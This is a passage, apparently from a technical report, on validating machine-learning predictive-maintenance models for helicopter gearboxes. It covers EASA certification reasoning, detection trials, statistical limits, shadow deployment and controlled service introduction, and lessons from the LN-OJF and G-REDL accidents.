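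EASA's worked example applies this idea to an indicator that rises with damage and has a fixed limit. The company works out the distribution of the indicator's values for the worst combination of aircraft, assembly and operating conditions, widens it because there is little data, and checks that it still lies clearly above the limit.

In the gearbox example, low engine power might reduce the indicator's average from 12 to 10. The margin shrinks to two standard deviations, which is no longer enough. The company can lower the limit to 4 and accept more false alerts. Or it can claim detection only once the damage is larger, but that shortens the prognostic interval and may require more frequent reviews.

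The engineers know why a flaked race produces knocks, why the knocks are weaker at low power, and why they get stronger as the flake grows. They can therefore choose the hardest conditions to test instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. EASA insists that detection gets easier as damage grows so that a later review will still find the damage if the company has slightly misjudged when it becomes detectable. If detection did not get easier, the same error could mean that some faults never become detectable.

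### Does the reasoning carry over to a learned model?

A physical test does not depend on how the alert is calculated. Engineers run a damaged gearbox on the rig and check whether the score passes the limit. If a learned model combines a few well-understood features and its score rises steadily in every test, the argument from margins can work much as it does for a single indicator.

Arguing from the margin between the scores and the alarm limit is weaker for a network that learns directly from raw vibration, partly because many classifiers are trained to give outputs close to 0 or 1. Seven damaged gearboxes might score between 0.97 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts them nearly 50 standard deviations above a limit of 0.5. The scatter is small because the classifier squeezes its outputs towards 1, so the margin does not make a miss practically impossible, and the next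 damaged gearbox could score 0.2.

The worst case is also harder to choose for a network. An engineer can predict that low power will weaken the knocks, but not that a new sensor bracket will lower the network's score. The benchmark results showed that a network may recognise individual bearings instead of their faults, which an engineer could not have predicted from the physics of flaking. Developers can find some weak points by adding noise recorded in flight, changing the signal strength and replaying every operating condition, but only those they think to look for.

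Developers also can't assume that the score rises with damage. A network trained on small pits may give a lower score to a large, worn pit. The developers should replay each test from the first sign of damage to the end and check that the score doesn't fall back below the limit.

If the developers also use the seven damaged gearboxes to train the model, they have no direct evidence left to test it with. They could train on six and test on the seventh, and repeat this until each gearbox has been the test case, but that tests seven slightly different models, none of which is the one that goes into service.

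EASA's route for machine learning is therefore usable, but a company should treat the Class 1 numbers as a minimum for a new technique. If it cannot justify an argument from margins, it needs 29 independent faults to demonstrate 90% sensitivity. A less demanding option is to keep an approved threshold and let the model add alerts but never cancel any. The model then cannot make the system miss a fault that the threshold would have caught, as long as the extra alerts do not overwhelm the analysts.

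### Blind trials in non-destructive testing

Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws without damaging the part, for example with ultrasound. The field has long had to show that its inspectors find cracks, and it can run larger trials because a cracked test plate costs much less than a cracked gearbox.

The standard method is a probability-of-detection trial. The organisers prepare plates with cracks of many known sizes, and also some sound plates. Inspectors examine them and report what they find. Statisticians then fit a curve to the hits and misses, often of the form

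POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀/a)^β)

where a is the crack size, a₅₀ the size found half the time, and β describes how steeply detection improves. If a₅₀ is 1 mm and β is 3.17, inspectors find 10% of cracks of 0.5 mm, 90% of cracks of 2 mm and 97% of cracks of 3 mm. The usual summary is the size at which the lower 95% confidence bound on the curve reaches 90%. It is larger than 2 mm here, because the trial contains a limited number of cracks.

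Similarly, the claim that a maintenance model detects 90% of flaking means little unless its developers state how large the flakes were. A model that finds only large flakes may leave too little time to act.

In a blind trial, the inspectors do not know which plates are cracked. For European nuclear plants, the inspection network ENIQ combines open or blind practical trials with a technical justification, which is a written case based on physics, modelling and earlier results. The justification covers flaws that nobody could put into a test plate, much as EASA uses physical reasoning to extend the results of a handful of fault tests.

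A blind trial of a learned model should also follow the rules for offline tests by freezing the model and excluding any test plate that supplied training data. Developers sometimes enlarge a training set by copying recorded crack signals into clean recordings, but this doesn't increase the number of different cracks in the set. If the model only marks suspicious places for an inspector, the trial has to include the inspector, who may dismiss a correct mark or stop checking unmarked places.

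Testing sound plates matters as much as testing cracked ones, because only sound plates can produce false positives. If N independent checks of sound plates give no false alerts, the upper 95% confidence bound on the false-positive rate is about 3/N. In the invented fleet, one alert in five was true at a false-positive rate of 0.02%. To show that the rate is no higher than this, the operator would need about 15,000 independent checks of sound plates without a false alert.

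Sensors fixed permanently to a structure complicate these trials. An inspector can carry a probe from plate to plate, but a fixed sensor records the same place thousands of times, and those readings are not independent. Each independent test of detection needs another structure with its own damage and sensors. *Development, Validation, Verification and Certification of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (Azzam and McFeat, 2016) gives guidance on such systems for British military aircraft. It keeps the existing airworthiness rules and adds interpretations for monitoring instead of proposing a separate standard.

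### LN-OJF: a failure that the monitoring did not reveal

All these trials measure how well a system finds the damage someone chose to test. On 29 April 2016, an EC 225 LP helicopter (LN-OJF) was flying from a North Sea oil platform to Bergen when a gear in its main gearbox broke. The gearbox seized and the main rotor came off. All 13 people on board died.

The gear was one of eight planet gears, which circle a central gear and also serve as the outer races of their own bearings. The Norwegian investigators traced the fracture to a tiny pit on a race. Cracks spread from the pit beneath the surface, turned towards the gear teeth and broke the rim. The cracks developed in at most 260 flight hours.

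Neither the helicopter's vibration monitoring system nor its detectors for metal chips in the oil gave a warning. The investigators found no malfunction of the chip detectors and no missed checks. The vibration data showed no rising trend in any monitored part, and the investigators concluded that the monitoring system, as designed, could not detect fatigue fractures in these gears.

Certification relied on the assumption that a bearing damaged by rolling contact would spall and that detectors would catch the metal before the gear failed. Most experience supported this, including the two bearings that spalled during the gear-tooth tests. This time, the three spalls that preceded the fracture released only 28 mm² of surface, and the detectors caught 12% of particles from that part of the gearbox. If each particle has an independent 12% chance of being caught, about 18 particles are needed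 for a 90% chance of catching at least one. A poor detector can therefore easily miss a crack that sheds only a few flakes, even though it would probably detect a heavily spalling bearing.

More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the false assumption that detectable damage always comes first. If the chip detectors had caught all 29 known cases of spalling, the usual formula would give a sensitivity of at least 90%, but only for spalling that sheds enough metal. That figure would not apply to a crack that grows mostly out of sight.

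The same kind of planet gear had already broken in 2009 on a related helicopter, G-REDL, which crashed off Scotland, killing 16 people. The only warning was one metal particle, found 36 flight hours before the crash and not recognised as a sign of damage to the gear. British investigators considered that a crack might start below the surface and stay undetectable until it broke through. They could not confirm this because part of the gear was never recovered. Airbus Helicopters and EASA responded mainly with better chip detection and stricter inspections.

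When the Norwegian report came out, EASA issued a statement, *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, asking readers to judge those decisions by what was known at the time. That is fair regarding the missing gear fragment, but even without the fragment, the company could have cut open scrapped gears to look for hidden cracks.

A few tests may include every variant of a part and still not show which one is weaker. Airbus had tested gearboxes with bearings from each supplier, and the bearings from the two suppliers later used in service were in good condition after the tests. Investigators learned only after the 2016 crash that one supplier's design had higher contact stress and had spalled more often in service. Both broken gears had bearings of that design.

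Neither of the simpler monitoring systems that failed in the LN-OJF accident depended on machine learning, so the accident does not show that machine learning would have failed too. A learned model might find patterns that engineers overlooked, but it cannot recover a signal that the sensors never recorded. No one had recordings of such a fracture to train it on.

The Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended that EASA set performance requirements for chip detection, which the certification rules lacked. It also recommended work towards a fail-safe gearbox, because it might not be possible to build an effective warning system that gives enough notice. Monitoring cannot protect adequately against some failure modes, so they need a better design.

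### Failure rates that testing cannot show

Fault tests measure how often a model misses damage. A different calculation applies to how often a dangerous event happens in service. If events occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λT = 3.0, so the upper 95% bound is

λ ≈ 3/T

A million hours without an event show that the rate is below about three per million hours. To show a rate of 1E-09 per hour, EASA's strictest safety objective, a company would need three billion hours without an event. The fleet of 1,000 helicopters in the earlier example would take 6,000 years to fly that many hours.

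This problem is well known from software. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take 1.1 million years of testing on average with one copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. The paper also considers fixing errors one by one and extrapolating the improvement. For six programs, removing the last necessary error would take between 19 and 66 years of testing, even under optimistic assumptions. Retraining a maintenance model after every miss has a similar problem, because the remaining misses become too rare to find.

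Running several programs and taking a vote would still require an impossible amount of testing, to show that their failures are independent enough. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the vote could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Three networks trained on the same few damaged bearings are particularly likely to make the same mistakes.

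Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion about complex software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements of less than 1E-09 failures per hour prompted the 1993 paper. The difficulty also arises outside aviation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry, recommends statistical testing but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to show that way.

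One reply is that engineers always know something before a test, from design reviews, physical calculations and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics combines this prior confidence with the test results. But an optimistic starting assumption can produce almost any answer, so a conservative Bayesian analysis requires only a limited prior claim and assumes the worst about everything else.

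Suppose that, before the tests, an assessor has confidence θ that a model misses at most 1% of faults. The company wants to show that it misses at most 10%. In the worst case compatible with this prior, the model misses either exactly 1% or just over 10%. After n detections without a miss, the assessor's confidence is

C = θ · 0.99ⁿ / (θ · 0.99ⁿ + (1 − θ) · 0.90ⁿ)

| Confidence before testing | After seven detections | Detections needed for 95% |
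|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 31 |
| 80% | 89% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 8 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident ends up just under 95% confident after seven tests, which is close to what EASA's numbers seem to require. Most of that confidence was there before the first test. Decades of use may justify it for a familiar vibration indicator, but someone has to justify the 90% for a newly trained network, and a high benchmark score is not a good justification.

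The same method helps little with a rate of 1E-09. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the rate is low enough, a million hours without a failure raise that confidence to no more than about 90.01% in the worst case, so the final confidence depends almost entirely on evidence from before the tests.

Another response is to change the design by pairing a complex system with one simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* uses this design and separates the actual chance of a dangerous failure, which is generally unknown, from the probability that an assessor can justify with the available evidence. If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 99% confident that the simple one is faultless, the chance that both fail is at most one in 100,000. This calculation doesn't assume that their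 failures are independent.

For maintenance, a learned model could run beside a plain threshold. The threshold's software might well be faultless, meaning that it does exactly what its specification says. But the threshold would also have to detect every dangerous kind of damage, and on LN-OJF a simple chip detector worked as designed and still detected nothing. The approach can therefore support a claim that the software will not fail, but not that every gear will give a warning before it breaks.

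## Shadow deployment and controlled introduction into service

Fault tests show whether a model detects damage that engineers chose, on machines they prepared, but not how well it performs on a working fleet, where data are incomplete and most machines are healthy. An operator can test this in stages, letting the model influence more decisions as the evidence grows. In shadow deployment, also called a silent run, the model processes live data but its output does not affect maintenance.

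No single regulation sets out all the stages below. The early stages are ordinary engineering precautions, and the two credit stages follow EASA's helicopter guidance. The example is again the imaginary gearbox bearing, for which the operator wants to inspect the magnetic plug every 100 flight hours instead of every 25.

| Stage | Who sees the output | What the team measures | What must hold before moving on |
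|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Developers and an independent tester | Faults found, warning time, false alerts | The model meets the acceptance criteria on machines it did not train on |
| Silent run on live data | A small review team, but not mechanics or planners | Missing data, delays, alert rate, agreement with inspection findings | Data arrive in time, the alert rate is within its limit, and the team can explain every known miss |
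| Alerts beside the existing inspections | Mechanics and planners as well | Findings after each alert, time taken to deal with it, damage on unflagged machines | Inspections are as thorough as before, and the fault tests support a credit |
| Partial credit (plug inspection every 50 hours) | The same people, with reports to the regulator | Whether the assumptions behind the approval hold in service | The regulator approves the full credit |
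| Full credit (every 100 hours) | The same people | The same assumptions | If one fails, the operator goes back to a shorter interval |

### Replay and the silent run

In a replay, the developers feed old records to the frozen model in the order in which they arrived, so that it never uses future data. The results depend heavily on the scoring rules. *Pneuma* (2026), a benchmark built from commercial aircraft data, puts each aircraft's flights in time order around every confirmed fault and treats a lead time of 100 flights as useful. It excludes the 500 flights before each fault and the 50 after it to keep early damage and the after-effects of repairs from contaminating the data. In service, however, operators cannot exclude the flights before a fault, because they do not know that it is coming.

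The evaluation requires the model to flag at least 10% of the flights in the warning period, then measures its precision. Flagging ten of the 100 flights before a fault can give enough warning for a repair. But a model could also reach 10% by flagging all 100 flights before one fault and none before nine others, so a replay also needs to count how many faults the model flagged in advance.

Replays also depend on the accuracy of old records. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) labels faults using operators' records, controller fault codes and maintenance records, and requires two of the three to agree. Unrecorded faults and unlogged repairs can still cause labelling errors. The paper also assumes that every sensor is correctly calibrated and assigned to the right machine. In a silent run, the team can check doubtful cases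 like these by inspecting the machine at the time.

Few silent runs on industrial equipment have been published, but a recent one from software shows how they can expose false alerts that offline tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks the output of an AI agent for signs of fabricated text. The program raised no false alerts in offline tests on four clean cases, but on its first day with live data it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. With alerts switched on, it would have raised the same false alert every day. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the program then ran for 26 days without raising an alert.

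Twenty-six days without a false alert is encouraging but limited evidence. If the chance of a false alert is the same every day, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it is below about 11%. The program also flagged nothing in those 26 days, so there is no example of a successful detection.

The same imbalance affects the invented fleet of 100 gearboxes. The acceptance criteria allow eight investigations of false alerts a year. Nobody investigates alerts during a silent run, so the review team has to judge which ones would have led to an investigation. A count of four or fewer false alerts that would have done so in a year-long run would support the limit with 90% confidence. The criteria also require the model to detect the damage in every one of at least 22 damaged bearings. The fleet develops only two faults a year, so the silent run would have to last about 11 years to include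 that many. Shadow deployment can therefore confirm the false-alert rate within a reasonable time, but most of the evidence on detection has to come from fault tests.

### When a silent run finds something dangerous

Suppose the score for one gearbox climbs steeply in the third month of a silent run. If the review team doesn't report it, a helicopter may fly with a failing bearing that somebody knew about. But if the team reports every alert, the run is no longer silent, and mechanics start to rely on a model that nobody has approved.

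Offshore helicopter operators already have a rule for approved monitoring. Alamond, Garrington and colleagues (2020), in *Health and Usage Monitoring Systems*, guidance from the industry body HeliOffshore, recommend that authorised staff check for exceeded limits at every download and act on them before the next flight. They also warn against putting pressure on mechanics to finish an investigation in time for the next scheduled departure. The guidance does not cover silent runs, but an operator can adapt it by fixing these rules in advance:

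1. A named person outside the maintenance team reads the output at least once per review interval. A silent run whose results stay unread until the end protects nobody.
2. The operator sets a danger level above the ordinary alert limit. If a score passes it, or the data suggest damage that could become dangerous before the next inspection, the reader tells the responsible engineer at once.
3. The engineer checks the machine by an approved method before its next flight. A clean magnetic plug may not settle the matter, because the chip detectors on LN-OJF gave no warning either. If doubt remains, the engineer keeps the helicopter on the ground and asks the manufacturer for help.
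4. The rule works in one direction only. A low score never justifies skipping or postponing an inspection.
5. The team saves the score before anyone opens the gearbox, keeps the case in the results and notes that the output influenced maintenance.

Lowering the danger level at which the team tells mechanics about an alert leaves less damage unreported, but it also reveals more alerts during the trial. Where a failure can kill, the operator should accept some disclosure. Each disclosure slightly reduces the trial's scientific value, but most alerts can still stay hidden from the mechanics.

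### Two live trials and their missing number

Once mechanics see the alerts, the operator learns what they find when they follow them up. Two recent industrial trials worked this way.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, predicted failures of graphics processors (GPUs) at ByteDance. For one type of memory failure, the offline version of their model caught 42% of cases, and 61% of its warnings were right. For live use they retuned the model to give fewer but more reliable alerts, because each one meant moving work to other machines and testing the suspect hardware. The system ran every 20 minutes for a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. After merging repeated warnings, it raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40, a precision of 80% (95% confidence interval 66% to 90%).

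Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aura*, monitored a valve that regulates the pressure of air taken from the engines of Boeing 777s and Airbus A320s at China Southern Airlines. In just over two months and 13,000 flights, their system raised no false alarms and one alert that maintenance records later confirmed as a real failure. They report that the alert prevented a possible delay or cancellation, and cite a Boeing estimate that each such detection saves about $50,000.

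Both results are useful to people who respond to alerts, but neither paper reports how many faults the model missed in service. ByteDance keeps its total failure count confidential, so Sun and colleagues could not publish the share of failures their model caught. The metro trial of point machines also lacks a count of missed faults.

The offline results do not show what share of failures either system caught in service. The ByteDance system used a different setting in service, so it may have caught more or less than 42% of failures. In the airline's offline tests, the model caught 62.5% of faults on the 777s and 34.5% to 41.4% on the A320s, with a threshold that allowed up to 5% false alarms. At 5%, 13,000 healthy flights would produce 650 false alarms. The live system produced none, so it probably used a stricter threshold or an extra filter, and may have caught a smaller share of faults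 than in the tests. Even if it missed nothing, one detection out of one shows only with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 5%.

Staff acted on the alerts in both trials, so neither was a silent run. Both fit a pattern that Meissner and colleagues describe in aviation, where current uses are mostly for non-critical tasks or for preventing unplanned breakdowns. There is even less published field evidence for parts whose failure can kill people.

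### Damage among the parts that nobody opened

Missed faults go uncounted partly because checking everything takes too much time. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for anomalies in daily production forecasts at the French electricity company EDF. Experts cannot review every forecast, so they receive a daily report of only the highest-ranked anomalies. This is a sensible use of their time, but the report does not show how many real anomalies ranked too low to be included.

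When mechanics open only the machines that a model flags, they learn whether the alerts were right, but damage on the other machines stays hidden until it grows or someone finds it another way. Statisticians call the resulting error "verification bias". Mechanics can correct for it by also opening some unflagged machines, chosen at random.

Suppose that a model checks 1,000 parts and flags 50, and mechanics find damage in 40 of those. Precision is 80%. If nobody opens any of the other 950 parts, the model appears to have found all the damage there is. The operator therefore picks 95 of the 950 at random, and mechanics find one damaged part among them. Each inspected part stands for ten unflagged ones, so the best estimate is that the model missed ten:

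sensitivity ≈ 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

Mechanics opened every flagged part but only a tenth of the others, so it would be wrong to calculate the detection rate as 40/41 = 98% from the damaged parts they saw.

The 80% sensitivity estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single damaged part. At 95% confidence, the model could have missed between 1 and 52 parts, which puts sensitivity between 43% and 98%. Even if the 95 inspections had found no damage, the model could have missed up to about 28 parts (one-sided 95% limit), and sensitivity could be as low as 59%.

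Narrowing the range takes many more inspections. To show with 95% confidence that the model found at least 90% of the damage, the operator would have to inspect about 430 of the 950 unflagged parts and find no damage. This may be practical for a part that a mechanic can check with a torch, but hardly for a gearbox that has to go back to the factory.

The operator can reduce the number of inspections needed by sampling a larger share of the parts that scored just below the alert limit, where missed damage is more likely. The estimate of missed damage then has to account for the different sampling rates. If mechanics open half of these parts and a twentieth of the rest, each damaged part found in the first group counts as 2 and each one found in the second counts as 20.

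The operator can also use parts that come off anyway, at overhaul or because they have reached their life limit. These parts tend to be older, so they are not a random sample, but nobody chose them because of the model. For monitoring that supports an operational rule, EASA says companies may need to examine parts that operators replaced after an alert, to confirm that the damage matched the indication. They also have to investigate the vibration data from parts whose damage was found by other means, if the system should have detected it.

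All these calculations assume that the inspection finds any damage present and takes place soon after the model scores the part. If a mechanic opens the part 200 hours later and finds damage, it may have begun after the score, in which case the model correctly classified the part as healthy.

### Repairs that remove the evidence

Predictions of remaining life are harder to check, because mechanics following the existing maintenance programme may replace a part before it fails. Suppose that during a silent run, the model predicts that a bearing will last another 60 hours. Ten hours later, a mechanic finds metal on the plug and replaces the bearing. The teardown can confirm that the bearing was damaged, but not whether it would have lasted another 50 hours or only five.

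The problem gets worse when people act on the model's alerts. At ByteDance, an alert led staff to move work away from the suspect machine. If a machine keeps running after that, the alert may have been false, or the lighter load may have postponed the failure. A model that triggers early repairs can appear to become less accurate because the failures it predicts no longer happen.

The operator can recover some of this information. A laboratory can measure the damage on each removed bearing and compare it with the damage expected at the predicted stage. It can also run some of the bearings on a test rig until they become unsafe. This gives a real failure time, though under the rig's loads and after removal has disturbed the bearing. For the remaining bearings, the team should record the time to removal as a minimum life, as with the censored histories in offline data.

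Like an offline test, a silent run cannot show what will happen once plug inspections are 100 hours apart. Extending the run provides more data only about the old maintenance programme.

### Partial credit and full credit

The operator must eventually start relying on the model, and a partial credit limits the risk of doing so. If the plug shows metal for at least 60 flight hours before the bearing becomes unsafe, inspections every 50 hours give a mechanic a chance to catch every bearing that the model misses. Inspections every 100 hours give that chance for only 60% of them. The operator can therefore begin with 50-hour inspections, which provide an independent check on the model while service data are collected.

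EASA allows controlled introduction into service when a company needs service data to complete its demonstration, for instance because demonstrating some effects would require extensive testing on the helicopter. The approval must state whether the company initially receives partial credit or none. The company has to support partial credit with suitable safety factors, and full credit normally needs a separate approval once the service data are available.

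A credit can also be limited to individual parts. By 2015, Sikorsky had used monitoring data for one-off life extensions of individual main rotor hubs, according to *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Case-by-case approval is slow, but a mistake affects one hub rather than the whole fleet.

Each step of the introduction must be reversible. According to Meissner and colleagues, the airline association IATA holds that operators must be able to opt out of health monitoring and fall back on traditional inspections. This option also protects an operator whose model performs badly in service, provided that mechanics still have the tools, instructions and practice to do those inspections.

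### EASA's controlled service introduction

After approving a monitoring system, EASA generally expects a controlled service introduction, a planned period in which the company uses service data to confirm the assumptions behind the approval. Unlike in shadow deployment, an operator can use the credit before this period ends, unless the approval states otherwise, so mechanics may already be skipping inspections while the company is still checking its assumptions.

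EASA reasons that a company can rarely confirm every assumption before entry into service, because that takes a great deal of data from real flights. EASA therefore expects the evidence at certification to give enough confidence on its own. This is reasonable if the remaining doubts concern details, such as how much the signal varies between helicopters. Leaving open whether the damage produces a detectable signal at all would be much riskier.

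For a new use of vibration monitoring, EASA recommends a controlled introduction into service with at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. All four minimums apply, so a large fleet that logs 5,000 hours in a month still has to continue for two years. The company should also cover the full range of operations, climates and ageing effects. The company may propose different numbers if the results remain complete and the conclusions valid.

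EASA suggests measures and targets as reference values, which each company adapts to its system. Some are easy to check in 5,000 hours, and others are almost impossible:

| Measure | Target | What it means in 5,000 fleet hours |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Fewer than 1E-03 per fleet flight hour | At most four |
| Alarms divided by alerts | Above 0.2 | More than one alert in five must lead to specific maintenance |
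| Helicopter downtime from alerts that do not become alarms | Below 0.1 hours per fleet flight hour | Less than 500 hours |
| Data reviews with some or all data missing | Below 0.1% | None, if reviews take place every 10 hours (500 reviews) |
| System faults that make a function unavailable | Fewer than 1E-05 per fleet flight hour | None, though even this proves little |
| In-service damage events identified | 100% | Every one, if any occur |

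Five false alarms in 5,000 hours give a rate of exactly 1E-03, which merely reaches the limit. Four would meet the target as an observed rate, but that could easily be luck. A system whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 44% chance of producing four or fewer. For a stricter test, the company can apply the usual confidence bound for rare events:

| False alarms in 5,000 hours | Observed rate per hour | Upper 95% bound |
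|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0E-04 |
| 1 | 2.0E-04 | 9.5E-04 |
| 2 | 4.0E-04 | 1.26E-03 |
| 5 | 1.0E-03 | 2.1E-03 |

The data would support the target with 95% confidence only if they included at most one false alarm. EASA does not ask for this confidence level, but a company that claims to have demonstrated the rate should state which of the two standards it has met. With two false alarms, it would need about 6,300 hours to meet the 95% standard.

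Demonstrating the target for system faults with the same confidence would take about 300,000 fault-free flight hours, so 5,000 hours of service can only show whether the company's reliability analysis was badly wrong.

The alarm-to-alert ratio can mislead because false alarms count as alarms. Suppose a system raises 20 alerts in 5,000 hours. Five lead to maintenance, and mechanics find real damage in only one of the five. The ratio is 5/20 = 0.25, and the four false alarms give a rate of 8E-04 per hour, so the system meets both targets although only one alert in 20 pointed to real damage. The company should therefore also report the share of alerts that mechanics confirmed as damage.

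EASA has companies calculate performance against the 100% target for damage only if damage occurs during the period. If each gearbox in the invented fleet flies 500 hours a year, two faults a year amount to one per 25,000 flight hours. There is then an 82% chance that 5,000 hours will pass without a fault, so the company could complete its controlled introduction without testing the model on a damaged bearing.

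EASA accepts that either the vibration monitoring or an independent check may find damage, so it is acceptable for a plug inspection to catch a damaged bearing that the model missed. But the company has to find out why the monitoring gave no indication and confirm that the miss does not undermine the certification assumptions. For the operator, one such miss matters more than thousands of uneventful flight hours, particularly if the next step is to inspect the plugs less often.

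The company typically calculates its results every 1,000 flight hours. At the first review, a single false alarm is enough to reach the limit, so early figures can look very bad or very good by chance. If a finding casts doubt on an assumption, the company must assess the effect on the approved use and, where necessary, report it to the authority responsible for continued airworthiness. The company may close the controlled introduction only when it has met the objectives. Where the results support the approval of a credit, EASA must agree that the service data confirm the assumptions.

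## How people and procedures turn alerts into repairs

Even if a model passes its fault tests and its controlled introduction, a helicopter can still crash after a correct alert. The alert can prevent the crash only if someone reads it, understands it and stops the damaged part from running in time.

### Where the time goes

Suppose that flaking in the imaginary gearbox bearing becomes detectable 45 flight hours before the bearing is unsafe, and that the helicopter flies five hours a day. The operator then has nine days. The delays below are invented, but none is unusual:

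| Step | Delay | Flight hours used | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next download | 2 days | 10 | 10 |
| Data transfer and processing | 2 days | 10 | 20 |
| Waiting for an analyst | 1 day | 5 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 1 day | 5 | 30 |
| Waiting for a new bearing | 4 days | 20 | 50 |
| Repair | 2 days | 0 (on the ground) | 50 |

However accurate the model is, the bearing becomes unsafe before its replacement arrives. If the operator instead grounds the helicopter as soon as the diagnosis is certain, it has used 30 hours and has 15 left. Waiting for the part then costs money but doesn't affect safety. An operator that can't easily stop a machine, such as a pump in a continuous chemical process, has to count the delivery time as well.

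For helicopters making many short flights, Alamond and colleagues recommend going no more than ten hours between downloads, the figure in the first row. One failed download would add another ten hours and leave the operator with five hours. Otherwise, they recommend a download at every return to the main base, with a signed record of each review.

The two days for data transfer come from airline practice. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by the Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes an alert for a valve that controls cooling air on the 737 MAX. The first version of the alert analysed recordings of whole flights, which typically took one to two days to transmit and process. Boeing then moved the detection to an onboard system that can raise the alert in real time. In the gearbox example, such a move would save ten flight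 hours without any improvement in the model.

Staff can also read an alert promptly and decide to wait. *Eurocopter AS332-L2, Super Puma, G-JSAR*, a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes such a case on another Super Puma. The monitoring system detected a possible problem in part of the main gearbox, and staff chose to watch the readings closely. During this period, a drive shaft for the oil cooler broke while the helicopter was hovering beside a North Sea platform. A warning light came on and the crew landed on the platform immediately. Close monitoring gives engineers more data but uses up some of the time left before failure, so it is safe only if they know roughly how fast the damage grows.

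### G-REDL: a warning that people found and misread

The planet gear whose failure brought down G-REDL in 2009 had shed a metal particle a week earlier. The AAIB's full account, *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), traces what happened to that warning.

A magnetic detector in the epicyclic module, the part of the gearbox that holds the planet gears, registered a warning when metal bridged a small gap. The detector had no light in the cockpit, and staff saw its warnings only after taking a data card from the helicopter to a computer on the ground.

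On 24 March the system recorded its first warning at 14:43 and a total of 667 by the end of the day. None appeared on the summary screens. The card held about ten hours of data, but the rotors had turned for longer, and the system had apparently not closed the card properly. With the card in that state, the ground software loaded all the data but displayed no alerts and printed no health report. One clue was that the day's operation had the same start and end time.

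The next morning the card closed normally and the alert appeared, but the helicopter had already left on its next flights, and staff let it continue. When it returned, engineers inspected the gearbox's detectors and found nothing. A second download showed 94 more warnings. An engineer removed the epicyclic detector again and found a particle 2.9 mm long and 0.8 mm wide.

The metal on the detector could have been harmless debris left when mechanics replaced the rotor head on 1 March, since the same job had left particles on the detectors of other helicopters. The maintenance manual still required the engineers to remove the epicyclic module and check a ring of magnets inside it for more metal, but they did not consult those instructions.

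The engineers had also noticed an odd vibration trend on a different gear. Thinking the problem was complex, they telephoned the manufacturer (Eurocopter at the time) instead of using its standard form for such queries. The manufacturer's specialist understood the particles to have come from the main module, below the epicyclic one, and passed this on verbally to a mechanical expert. The manufacturer replied by email, naming a general procedure for identifying particles and saying the helicopter could fly the next morning if nothing abnormal turned up. The engineers took this as the full list of necessary work, but the manufacturer had assumed that they had already completed the task in the manual.

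The general procedure described particles in words, without photographs. The engineers decided from the particle's appearance that it was silver or cadmium plating, which the procedure called "unimportant", and cancelled a gearbox replacement they had begun to plan. They still checked the detectors at every turnaround in Aberdeen and found no more metal.

On 1 April the chip warnings resumed three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but only the data card recorded them. The co-pilot radioed the company that the helicopter was serviceable, finishing the message 2.5 seconds before the first cockpit warning.

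The vibration trend that prompted the telephone call was false, caused by an anomaly in the ground software. Jarvis and Sleight think that if the engineers had found the particle without the false trend, they would probably have followed the manual and not called anyone. The false alert changed how the staff handled a real warning, so false alerts can do more harm than wasting time.

The 667 unseen warnings probably mattered less, because staff learned of the problem about 18 hours after the first warning, a week before the accident. The investigators could not establish what caused the warnings. Most came 15 or 16 seconds apart, almost the shortest interval the system could record, and a loose chip would be unlikely to produce that pattern. It is also uncertain whether the skipped task would have saved the helicopter, because nobody knows whether the magnets held more metal.

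### Why a better model would have met the same obstacles

G-REDL's monitoring system calculated fixed indicators from vibration data and did not use machine learning. It compared about 19% of the indicators with limits, but none of the bearing indicators had a limit.

The investigators also had GE Aviation reanalyse the data with a newer anomaly detector built from fleet data. The detector found no anomaly related to the failed gear, although errors in the system's settings had made some of the bearing data invalid. A more capable model would probably have found nothing in the same data, and any alert it did raise would still have depended on the same data card, ground screen and telephone call.

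Several of the report's 17 recommendations therefore concern people and information. They include:

- clearer instructions for identifying particles
- a cockpit warning from the epicyclic detector
- laboratory examination of critical parts that mechanics reject
- detailed reports to operators on the condition of parts they have removed

A research trial for the UK CAA showed why operators need reports on gearboxes removed for unusual vibration or metal particles. Its researchers could not obtain any, so analysts often could not tell what a trend meant. G-REDL's operator now requires written confirmation of every technical telephone conversation with a manufacturer.

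The data-card fault happened again in July 2010, on another helicopter. Two months later, the operator told staff to compare the start and end times after every download. Validation should deliberately include such faults, because a screen without alerts can mean either that the machine is healthy or that data is missing.

### False alerts, trust and automation bias

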